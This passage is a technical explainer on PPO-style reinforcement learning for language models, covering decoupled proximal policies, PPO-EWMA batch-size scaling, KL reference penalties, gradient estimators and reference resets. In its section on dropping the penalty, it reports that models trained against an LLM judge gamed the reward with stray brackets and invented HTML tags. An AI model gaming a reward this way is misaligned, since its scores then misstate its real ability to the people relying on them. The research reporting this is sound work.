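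*Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay* (Wang, Bapst and colleagues, 2016) had already used separate behavior and proximal policies. It trained on replayed data from the behavior policy $\mu$, capped the ratio $\pi_\theta/\mu$, and kept each update near a proximal policy whose weights were a running average of past weights. PPO's clip did not exist yet, so the method limited updates by adjusting the gradient to satisfy a KL constraint.

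IMPACT is closer to decoupled PPO. Luo, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *IMPACT*, ran PPO with many workers that collected data asynchronously, and used a periodically refreshed "target network" as a common anchor. Their ratio was

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\max(\pi_{\text{target}},\ \mu/\rho)},$$

with $\rho = 2$ in their main settings. Unless the worker's probability is more than twice the target's, this reduces to $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{target}}$ and the policy that drew the action drops out. IMPACT does correct for the worker's policy in its advantage estimates, but it has no full behavior weight on the action. So it is a precursor of the separate anchor rather than of the whole decoupled objective.

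In experiments by Luo and colleagues, dividing by the worker's policy gave stable training but poor scores, while dividing by the target alone led to sudden drops midway through training. A wide range of intervals for refreshing the target worked, but training failed when they refreshed it every one to four updates. They also report that refreshing too rarely slowed learning.

In the same year as the decoupled objective, Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2021) proposed another clip for old data in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse*. They clip the ratio $\pi_\theta/\mu$ to the band $\pi_{\text{prox}}/\mu \pm \varepsilon$, where $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ is the policy at the start of the update, as in PPO. Decoupled PPO's band has the same center, but its width is proportional to $\pi_{\text{prox}}/\mu$, with edges at $(1 \pm \varepsilon)\pi_{\text{prox}}/\mu$.

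The table applies the three rules to two actions that both had probability 0.20 when the data was collected, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Under the anchor, one now has probability 0.25 and the other 0.05. The weights are computed at the start of the update, when the current policy equals the anchor.

| Method | Weight, risen to 0.25 | Band of probabilities | Weight, fallen to 0.05 | Band of probabilities |
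|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled PPO | 1.25 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| IMPACT | 1 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| Queeney and colleagues | 1.25 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.01 to 0.09 |

Decoupled PPO and the method of Queeney and colleagues both give the correct importance weights of 1.25 and 0.25, but they differ in how much they allow the probabilities of rare actions to change.

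### What batch size-invariance means

Hilton and colleagues developed the decoupled objective to achieve batch size invariance, though it also handles stale data. They call an algorithm batch size-invariant to the extent that adjusting other settings can restore its original behavior after a change in batch size. They measure behavior against the number of examples processed, so halving the batch size should double the number of steps and leave the learning curve about the same. This lets a researcher tune the settings on a large cluster and then convert them by formula for a machine with less memory.

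Plain stochastic gradient descent is batch size-invariant when batches are small. Two steps with batch size $n$ and learning rate $\alpha$ are nearly the same as one step with batch size $2n$ and learning rate $2\alpha$. The only difference is that the second of the two steps uses a gradient computed after the first has moved the weights a little. The approximation fails near a critical batch size, where the signal in the gradient is about as large as the noise.

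Adam, the optimizer in most PPO runs, needs a different rule. It divides each gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. With small batches, that size comes mostly from noise, which grows by a factor of $\sqrt{c}$ when the batch shrinks by a factor of $c$. This means Adam already reduces the effective learning rate by a factor of $\sqrt{c}$, and dividing the step size by another $\sqrt{c}$ gives the full reduction by $c$.

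PPO has two batch sizes: the amount of data in each gradient step and the amount collected in each round. Changing the number of parallel machines scales both by the same factor, and Hilton and colleagues want to compensate for this change. The optimizer rules handle the first batch size, but the second is harder to compensate for because standard PPO replaces its proximal policy at the start of each round.

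Suppose a round has 65,536 game steps in eight minibatches. If the round and its minibatches both shrink by a factor of four, the round still has eight gradient steps but only 16,384 game steps. The anchor is a quarter as old, measured in game steps, and the policy has had less time to move away from it. Fewer ratios reach the edge of the clipping band and the KL penalty pulls less strongly, so the policy can change faster per game step.

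Hilton and colleagues compare the KL penalty to a rubber band between the current policy and the anchor, with a pull roughly proportional to the distance between their weights. Halving the anchor's age roughly halves that distance, so doubling the penalty coefficient should compensate. A grid search on one game, StarPilot, confirmed this for moderate changes. When the researchers kept halving the age and doubling the coefficient, performance gradually got worse, probably because the direction from a very recent anchor to the current policy is mostly noise.

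### PPO-EWMA and its scaling rules

The alternative is to hold the anchor's age constant. An exact solution would use the policy from a fixed number of gradient steps ago, but this means storing a copy of the network for every step in between. PPO-EWMA replaces these copies with one exponentially weighted moving average of the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{prox}} = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{t}\beta_{\text{prox}}^{k}\,\theta_{t-k}}{\sum_{k=0}^{t}\beta_{\text{prox}}^{k}}.$$

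Here $t$ is the number of gradient steps so far, $\theta_{t-k}$ are the weights from $k$ steps ago, and $\beta_{\text{prox}}$, between 0 and 1, is the decay rate. The program updates the average after every gradient step and needs to store only the average. The proximal policy is the network with these averaged weights. It changes at every step, so the program has to recompute its probabilities for each minibatch, whereas ordinary PPO computes them once per batch.

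The average age of the weights in this sum, once training has run for a while, is the center of mass:

$$\text{center of mass} = \frac{1}{1-\beta_{\text{prox}}} - 1.$$

If both batch sizes shrink by a factor of $c$, the center of mass has to grow by a factor of $c$, because each gradient step now covers less data. For a batch four times smaller, the Adam step size is divided by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ and the center of mass goes from 8 steps to 32. The new decay rate is $1 - 1/33 \approx 0.970$, up from $1 - 1/9 \approx 0.889$. With the default Procgen settings, the rules give:

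| | 256 parallel games | 64 parallel games | 1 game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game steps per round | 65,536 | 16,384 | 256 |
| Game steps per gradient step | 8,192 | 2,048 | 32 |
| Adam step size | 0.0005 | 0.00025 | 0.000031 |
| Center of mass, in gradient steps | 8 | 32 | 2,048 |
| Decay rate | 0.889 | 0.970 | 0.9995 |
| Center of mass, in game steps | 65,536 | 65,536 | 65,536 |

Some PPO implementations also normalize advantages using their mean and standard deviation. They have to estimate both over $c$ times as many rounds, or the estimates become too noisy.

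The rules work only if the amount of data in each gradient step stays well below the critical batch size and the program makes only one pass over each batch. With tiny batches, making several passes means training on the same few examples many times in a row, which is much like raising the learning rate.

### How well the scaling worked

PPO makes three passes over each batch by default on Procgen, so Hilton and colleagues tested invariance with phasic policy gradient (PPG), a variant that makes one pass and alternates policy training with a separate auxiliary phase. They started with 256 parallel copies of each game and reduced the number by factors of four until only one remained. They also increased the number of rounds of policy training between auxiliary phases to keep the amount of data between them the same.

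The final score, rescaled to make the games comparable and averaged over all 16, differed by 0.052 between the largest and smallest batch sizes. Much of this came from Heist, where the difference was 0.55; without it, the average difference was 0.019. Adjusting Adam's own decay rates didn't fix the discrepancy in Heist, which remains unexplained.

They then left out one adjustment at a time. The table gives the difference in final score from the run with 256 games, beyond the difference that remained with every adjustment in place:

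| What they left out | 64 games | 16 games | 4 games | 1 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam step size adjustment | 0.046 | 0.347 | 0.621 | 0.709 |
| Advantage normalization adjustment | −0.014 | −0.033 | 0.054 | 0.224 |
| Decay rate adjustment | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.027 | 0.041 |
| The moving average itself | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.042 | 0.030 |

With a single game, the learning rate mattered about 17 times as much as the decay rate. The proximal policy's effect was statistically significant at nearly every batch size, but small. Hilton and colleagues think the effect was small because PPG is fairly insensitive to the strength of its KL penalty. An algorithm that relies more on its proximal policy might show a larger effect, but these results don't establish that. Someone moving a run to smaller batches should adjust the learning rate first.

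The moving average also helped a little at the normal batch size. Its decay rate was tuned on eight of the games, using only PPG, and it then beat the ordinary anchor on all eight remaining games for both PPO and PPG. The paper's explanation is that averaging makes the anchor less noisy.

The gain requires 30% more computation in PPO, not counting the game itself. For each game step, PPO makes one forward pass to collect data and three training passes. Each training pass takes as much computation as three forward passes, so the total is equivalent to ten forward passes. Using the average adds three more. In PPG, the increase is only 2.3%.

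For runs with one pass per batch, Hilton and colleagues suggest watching the fraction of ratios that the clip affects. A value far above 10% often means that the learning rate is too high. A value far below 1% suggests that the anchor is too recent, so larger rounds or a slower moving average may help. In language-model runs with one gradient step per batch, the clip does nothing with an ordinary anchor, but it can still act with a moving average because the average lags behind the current policy.

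### Trust region or speed limit

The usual justification for limiting PPO's updates is that data is informative only about policies similar to the one that produced it. In the TRPO paper, Schulman and colleagues proved a version of this. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected reward and $L_{\text{old}}(\pi)$ its estimate in the states that $\pi_{\text{old}}$ visits. Then

$$J(\pi) \ge L_{\text{old}}(\pi) - C\,\max_s D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi),\qquad C = \frac{4\gamma\,\max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

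where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. Maximizing the right-hand side can never make the policy worse. On this account, the updates have to stay in a "trust region" around the policy that collected the data.

Hilton and colleagues argue that the trust region should be centered on a recent policy rather than on the behavior policy. In their runs that decoupled the proximal policy from the behavior policy, training went well even when the current policy was several rounds away from the behavior policy, as long as it stayed close to a recent one. In their view, PPO needs a limit on how fast the policy changes. They speculate that PPO is better understood as a natural policy gradient method.

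The ordinary gradient is the direction in which reward rises fastest per unit of change in the weights. The natural gradient is the direction in which it rises fastest per unit of change in the policy, as measured by the KL divergence. The KL-penalized objective leads to it directly. For a small change $\Delta$ from the anchor's weights, the gain in reward is about $g^\top\Delta$, where $g$ is the ordinary gradient, and the KL divergence is about $\frac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F\Delta$, where $F$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. Maximizing the gain minus $\lambda$ times the divergence gives

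$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\lambda}F^{-1}g,$$

which is a natural gradient step. The behavior policy is needed to estimate $g$ from samples, but it has no part in limiting the step. (PPO only takes a few ordinary gradient steps toward this solution, so the match is approximate.)

This reading seems to conflict with the TRPO experiments, where the natural gradient with a fixed penalty did well on two easier control problems but never learned to move a simulated hopper or walker forward. TRPO, with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, solved all four. Hilton and colleagues reply that constraints were easier to tune in 2015, and that clipping and better normalization have since removed most of that advantage.

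The conflict is weaker than it looks, because both methods in the 2015 comparison measured change from the policy that had collected the data. The experiment compared two ways of choosing a step size and didn't test where the limit should be centered. It also doesn't show that a hard constraint is necessary. In later robotics experiments, Tomar and colleagues used a KL penalty with no constraint and got better average scores than TRPO on five of six tasks, though TRPO did better on the humanoid task.

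The bound is also too loose to support strong conclusions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ is 39,600 times the largest advantage. Schulman and colleagues noted that this coefficient would make the steps very small, so they replaced the penalty with a limit on the average KL divergence, which they set to 0.01 in their robotics experiments.

Still, distance from the behavior policy must matter. Queeney and colleagues extended the improvement bound to data from several past policies, and the bound's penalty grows with the distance between the new policy and each policy that supplied data. A follow-up, *Generalized Policy Improvement Algorithms with Theoretically Supported Sample Reuse* (2022), describes this dependence as the downside of reusing samples.

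The triangle inequality connects the two views. The distance from the new policy to an old one is at most the sum of the sizes of the updates in between. Queeney and colleagues measure distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and show that clipping approximately limits each update to $\varepsilon/2$, or 0.1 at the usual $\varepsilon = 0.2$. A policy trained on data from four updates ago is five updates from the policy that collected the data, counting the current one, so the distance is at most about 0.5. It is usually less, because successive updates don't all move the policy in the same direction.

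Limiting how fast the policy changes therefore also limits its distance from the behavior policy, provided the data isn't too old. This matches the Procgen results, where a recent proximal policy worked better at low staleness, and using the behavior policy as the proximal policy became useful only when the data was very stale. The claim that only the speed of change matters is a good approximation at low staleness but fails when the data is very stale.

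### Does recomputing the anchor give batch size-invariance?

According to Li, verl's decoupled mode, which recomputes the anchor before training on each batch, "achieves batch size invariance". The stated reason is that combining data from several workers or from a replay buffer changes the effective behavior policy but not a separate anchor.

Recomputing the anchor is useful, but the anchor's age still depends on the batch size because it is replaced with every batch. InstructGPT splits each batch of 512 answers into eight minibatches of 64, so over the eight gradient steps the anchor is on average 3.5 steps, or 224 answers, old. With batches of 128 and minibatches of 16, the average age is still 3.5 steps but only 56 answers. PPO-EWMA is designed to keep the anchor's age in answers from changing with the batch size.

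In a simpler counterexample, the data is fresh and the numerics match, so decoupled mode is identical to standard PPO, which Li describes as sensitive to batch size.

The exception is a run in which clipping never takes effect, for instance because the run takes only one gradient step per batch. The anchor's age then makes no difference as long as no behavior weight reaches its cap, so recomputing the anchor doesn't contribute to invariance. The usual learning-rate rules may be enough to make such a run invariant.

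It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The closest test is the Procgen runs without a moving average, which also replaced the anchor every round and lost at most 0.042 in normalized score. For language models, the loss could be smaller if clipping is rare, or larger if a run takes many steps per batch. It is more accurate to say that verl's decoupled mode makes the anchor's age independent of how stale the data is. Making the age independent of the batch size as well would require a moving average, or a saved copy of the policy from a fixed number of answers ago.

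## What the fixed reference policy controls

The penalty for diverging from the fixed reference policy limits where the policy ends up after hundreds of updates, because it changes the objective and therefore which policy is best. Clipping only limits how far the policy moves in one update.

Let $R(y)$ be the reward for a whole answer $y$. The penalized objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}\right].$$

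The numerator becomes a probability distribution after division by its sum over all answers, $Z$. Call this distribution $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},\qquad J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same identity to show that maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing the distance to $\pi^*$.

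Suppose the reference policy gives answer A, with reward 1, a probability of 0.2, and answer B, with reward 0, a probability of 0.8. The optimum then depends on $\beta$ as follows:

| $\beta$ | Probability of A at the optimum | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 1.61 |

Neither $\mu$ nor $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ appears in the formula for $\pi^*$, so the optimum would be the same even if the data came from an engine ten updates behind and the clipping anchor moved at every step. These two policies affect the path training takes and whether it reaches the optimum.

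If two answers have the same reward, $\pi^*$ keeps them in the same proportion as the reference policy does. With a checked reward of 0 or 1 and a small $\beta$, the optimum is therefore close to the reference policy restricted to its correct answers. At $\beta = 0.001$, the formula multiplies the weight of a correct answer by $e^{1000}$. A penalty this small hardly limits how strongly the model favors correct answers, but it still affects which correct answers the model gives.

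GRPO weakens the penalty further. Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation $s$ changes the gradient's direction in the same way as multiplying $\beta$ by $s$. With rewards of 0 and 1, $s$ is at most 0.5, and about 0.1 for a prompt the model gets right 1% of the time. The effective $\beta$ also changes as the model improves, so no single $\pi^*$ describes a whole GRPO run.

### How small steps add up

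If a token has probability 0.01 under the reference policy and each round of training raises its probability by 20%, the edge of the usual clipping band, its probability reaches 0.38 after 20 rounds, 38 times its reference value. The other tokens together lose less than 10% of their probability in any one round, so if they all shrink by the same proportion, no token's per-round probability ratio leaves the band.

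In this example, the KL divergence between consecutive policies never exceeds 0.01, but the divergence from the reference policy reaches 1.11. That is far more than the sum of the per-step divergences, because for small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance between policies.

If this token has a reward of 1, all others have 0, and the penalty has $\beta = 1$, the token's optimal probability is 0.027, which it reaches between the fifth and sixth rounds. Raising the probability further would add more penalty than reward, however many rounds follow. Clipping sets no such limit, and *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) gives this as the reason for the penalty in RLHF, because a clipped policy can still end up exploiting the reward model after enough rounds.

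### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

Early RLHF put the penalty inside the reward. Ziegler and colleagues did so in 2019, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and InstructGPT did the same. The reward for each token becomes

$$r'_t = r_t - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy before the updates on the batch begin. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward model's score usually comes at the end of the answer, while the penalty applies at every token. GRPO instead made the penalty a separate term in the loss, as in the full objective above.

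| | Penalty in the reward | Penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| When the program computes it | Once, before the updates | At every gradient step |
| Advantage | The baseline and any normalization apply to it | Unaffected |
| Clip | Can remove it along with the reward | Never removes it |
| Effect of drift at one token | Lowers the return of that token and all earlier ones | Changes the gradient of that token only |

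The earlier example token had $\pi_{\text{prox}} = 0.25$, $\pi_{\text{ref}} = 0.10$ and an advantage of +1. With $\beta = 0.04$, a penalty in the reward subtracts 0.04 × log 2.5 ≈ 0.037 and leaves an advantage of about 0.96, ignoring the baseline and later tokens. If the token's probability then rises to 0.32, its proximal ratio is 1.28 and the clip removes its gradient, including the penalty's contribution. A penalty in the loss would still push the probability down, with a factor of 0.028.

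A penalty in the reward can also change the sign of a small advantage. If the advantage had been +0.02, the penalty would make it −0.017, and the clip would then block large decreases in the token's probability instead of large increases.

When the penalty is part of the reward, GRPO's normalization can turn even a very small penalty into a full-sized update. Suppose all four answers to a prompt are correct, each earning a reward of 1, and their total log ratios to the reference are 10, 12, 14 and 16. Without a penalty, the group contributes nothing to the update. With $\beta = 0.001$, the rewards become 0.990, 0.988, 0.986 and 0.984. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation of about 0.0022 gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Variants of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation avoid this.

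### What the gradient really penalizes

The penalty in the loss is usually $\hat{D}_t$, the K3 estimator. The plain log ratio, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is K1. Both equal the KL divergence when averaged over samples from the current policy. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that this equality does not hold for their gradients.

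The KL divergence depends on the policy in two ways: the policy draws the samples, and its probabilities appear in the quantity being averaged. For any estimator $k$, the gradient therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta k] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta].$$

Automatic differentiation of a loss gives only the first part, because it can't differentiate through the sampling, while a penalty in the reward gives only the second.

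Differentiating K1 in the loss gives $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which is zero when averaged over samples from $\pi_\theta$, so the term adds noise but no regularization. For K3, the average gradient is the average of $-(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which is the gradient of $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, with the two policies in the wrong order. K2, which is half the squared log ratio, is a biased estimate of the KL divergence but has the right gradient.

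(The names for the two orders are unreliable. Tang and Munos call $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ the reverse KL, while many other papers use that name for $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$.)

How much does the order matter? Here is the strength of the pull toward a 50/50 reference policy, measured as the derivative with respect to the log odds of A:

| Current probability of A | Intended gradient | K3 in the loss | K1 in the loss |
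|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.222 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.046 | 0.490 | 0 |

K3 works fine close to the reference, but far from it K3 pulls the policy back about ten times as hard as intended. It also has a different optimum, $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - R(y))$, where $\lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example with $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{A}) = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the wrong answer has a probability of 7.8% under this optimum, compared with 0.02% under $\pi^*$.

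Experiments by Tang and Munos fit this pattern. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with a verifiable reward, K3 and the correct gradient gave about the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, it started far from its target, and K3 did little to reduce the intended divergence.

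Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared both estimators in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, again with a checked reward:

| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
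| K3 in the loss | Policies in the wrong order | Stable |

Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward scored higher. For Qwen at $\beta = 0.05$, its scores were on average 6% higher, in relative terms, on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 16% in mathematics and 4% in the sciences.

The estimator may not be the whole explanation, because the position of the penalty changed too. Each token affects what the model writes next and therefore how far later tokens drift from the reference. A penalty in the reward includes this effect through the return, while a penalty in the loss leaves it out. Tang and Munos found that including this effect reduced the divergence faster in their imitation experiment.

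nano-verl's PPO page lists separate switches for the penalty's two positions, both off by default. It also lists the options "k1+" and "k3+", which use K1 or K3 for the penalty's value but K2 for its gradient.

### The importance weight on the KL term

All of this assumes that the tokens come from the current policy, but they come from $\mu$. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that GRPO corrects for this in its reward term but not in its KL term, which lacks the total ratio, $\pi_\theta/\mu$. DeepSeek adopted a correction of this kind. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has plain K3 in the loss, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies K3 by the ratio of the current policy to the old one.

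The weight does more than correct the sampling. Since it contains $\pi_\theta$, it has a gradient of its own:

$$\nabla_\theta\left[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}\hat{D}_t\right] = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}\left[\hat{D}_t + 1 - \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\right]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta.$$

The $\hat{D}_t$ in the middle expression comes from differentiating the weight, and it is the part of the gradient that automatic differentiation misses without the weight. The weighted K3 term therefore penalizes the KL divergence with its arguments in the right order, even on fresh data, where the weight equals 1. But if the program treats the weight as a constant, as it does with the behavior weight in the clipped term, the weight still corrects for sampling but the order is wrong again.

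For the example token, with $\mu = 0.20$, $\pi_\theta = 0.28$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}} = 0.10$, plain K3 multiplies the gradient by 1 − 0.10/0.28 ≈ 0.64. The weighted version multiplies it by 1.40 × 1.03 ≈ 1.44, more than twice as much.

The difference is much larger for tokens whose probability under the current policy has fallen close to zero. Suppose $\pi_{\text{ref}} = 0.30$, $\mu = 0.01$ and $\pi_\theta = 0.001$. Plain K3 gives a factor of 1 − 300 = −299. At $\beta = 0.04$, this pushes the token's probability up about twelve times as hard as an advantage of +1 would at a ratio of 1. The weighted factor is 0.1 × log(0.001/0.30) ≈ −0.57. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the very large factors from plain K3 cause noisy updates that gradually degrade the model's samples and destabilize training.

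The estimate that DeepSeek calls unbiased is unbiased for the next token but not for the whole answer, because the text before each token also came from $\mu$. Correcting for that requires the product of all earlier ratios, which has enormous variance. Shah and colleagues say that none of their four versions gives an unbiased gradient for whole answers once the data is off-policy.

Summing over the whole vocabulary at each position avoids weighting the sampled token. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) develops estimators of this type. They have lower variance but use more memory, and they still leave the earlier text uncorrected.

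The objective's optimum, $\pi^*$, doesn't depend on $\mu$, but a loss with missing or approximate importance weights has a different gradient, so training may settle somewhere else. According to *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), off-policy training keeps $\pi^*$ as a stationary point only if it uses importance weights for whole answers or combines the KL penalty with a particular optimal baseline.

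### Which engine should compute the reference probabilities

The trainer has to compute $\pi_\theta$ because training needs its gradient. The trainer should also compute $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with the same numerical precision and settings, because the penalty depends on the ratio of the two probabilities and a numerical error that affects both mostly cancels.

At the first step of a run, the current and reference policies have identical weights, so the penalty should be zero. Suppose that, because their arithmetic differs, the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.20 and the rollout engine gives it 0.21. If the engine supplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, K3 has a gradient factor of 1 − 0.21/0.20 = −0.05, and the penalty pushes the trainer's probability up even though the weights haven't changed. The penalty is then lowest at the weights that bring the trainer's probabilities closest to the engine's,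 rather than at the starting weights.

A penalty in the reward can go wrong in a similar way if the program takes the engine's logged probability as the current policy. The log ratio then splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\mu}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \log\frac{\mu}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}.$$

The last term does not depend on the reference policy. Its average over the engine's samples is $D_{\text{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prox}})$, which is never negative, so the mismatch between engine and trainer always increases the measured drift on average.

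The importance weight on the KL term is different because its denominator must be the probability the inference engine gave the token when sampling it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* defines its old policy as the probability returned by the inference framework, but only where it describes a separate rule for discarding answers. If the KL weight uses the same probability, it corrects for both staleness and numerical differences between the engine and the trainer. A weight based on the trainer's stored probabilities would correct only for staleness.

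### When dropping the penalty is safe

Many recent runs with checked rewards have no reference penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, sets the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo among models trained without a penalty, and Kimi among those that kept one for stability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* varies the penalty's strength by domain and reports that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none.

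Whether this is safe depends mostly on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with and without a penalty, using three kinds of reward. For the first, a learned reward model, they measured how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers. For the other two, in which either a language model or a fixed rule checked answers to grade-school math problems, they measured true accuracy.

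| Reward in training | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Learned reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Rule-based check | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule-based check | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% |

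The 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 37.5% on the mathematics problems, so training against the judge without a penalty destroyed nearly all of its ability to solve them. In the judge experiments, models learned to get undeserved rewards by adding stray brackets and invented HTML tags. With a rule-based check, the penalty didn't help and may have reduced the smaller model's accuracy. The researchers didn't tune $\beta$ for mathematics, though, so a weaker penalty might have reduced it less.

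A learned reward model is most accurate on text like its training data, which usually comes from a model close to the reference policy. As the policy drifts from the reference, it produces answers unlike those people have compared. A rule that checks a number against the right answer works equally well however far the policy drifts, although the policy can still game it. Ackermann and colleagues found that, without regularization, a small model put too much weight on an easy reward for formatting.

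The penalty doesn't fully protect against a bad reward model either. Suppose every answer has a true reward of 0, but the reward model mistakenly gives 10 to just one answer, whose reference probability is one in a million. At $\beta = 0.5$, the formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies that answer's weight by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so the optimum gives it 99.8% of the probability. If the reward could never exceed 1, the answer's weight would be multiplied by at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) makes the general point that a KL penalty doesn't protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, where very large errors aren't rare enough.

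Stability is a separate reason to keep the penalty. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown with asynchronous data, at three levels of staleness. With $\beta = 0.005$, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both kept training stable, while the run without a penalty was unstable. The reward was automatically checked, so protection from a faulty reward model can't explain the benefit. A policy held near a fixed point also stays closer to its recent versions, which probably makes stale data less harmful, but the reference doesn't replace the behavior weight.

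### Resetting the reference

A fixed reference can also limit progress in a long training run. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which trained a reasoning model for an unusually long time, found that the KL penalty came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. The researchers kept the penalty but periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and reset the optimizer's running averages.

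Each reset changes the optimum. If every round of training reaches its optimum before the next reset, then after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{kR(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference. This is the optimum for a fixed reference with a penalty of $\beta/k$. In the two-answer example, two rounds at $\beta = 1$ give A a probability of 0.649, the same as a single run at $\beta = 0.5$.

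Resetting the reference policy worked better than lowering $\beta$ when Ackermann and colleagues compared the two on summarization. They trained with a learned reward model and used a separate, larger reward model to stand in for the true preferences. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resetting the reference every 200 steps raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. No fixed $\beta$ matched this, and neither did lowering $\beta$ on the schedule that the formula suggests. A run with $\beta = 0.06$ and no resets had a similar training reward after 1,200 steps to one with $\beta = 0.3$ and resets, but the true reward was much higher with resets.

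The optimum is the same in theory, so the benefit must come from how training reaches it. The researchers think each round settles into a region where small changes to the weights matter little and the reward model is more accurate. In the summarization experiment, however, resets helped only three of the four models. The exception was the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which scored 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without. On general instructions, resets did worse than an ordinary penalty for two of three model sizes.

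Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why the path matters. They construct a problem in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, yet the plain policy gradient needs exponentially many steps to get close to the optimum. Other fairly good answers gain probability first, which pushes the best answer's probability close to zero and makes the gradient that would raise it again very small. A fixed penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is too weak to prevent this.

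With resets, improvements can accumulate even if the penalty is strong in every round. If training solves each round exactly, the shortfall in reward after $t$ rounds is at most $\beta\log(C)/t$, where $C$ is the average number of attempts the starting model needs to produce a best answer. With $C = 6$ and $\beta = 1$, the shortfall is below 0.1 after 18 rounds. The constructed problem is a worst case with a single prompt, so it shows that a fixed reference can stall a run but doesn't measure how often this happens.

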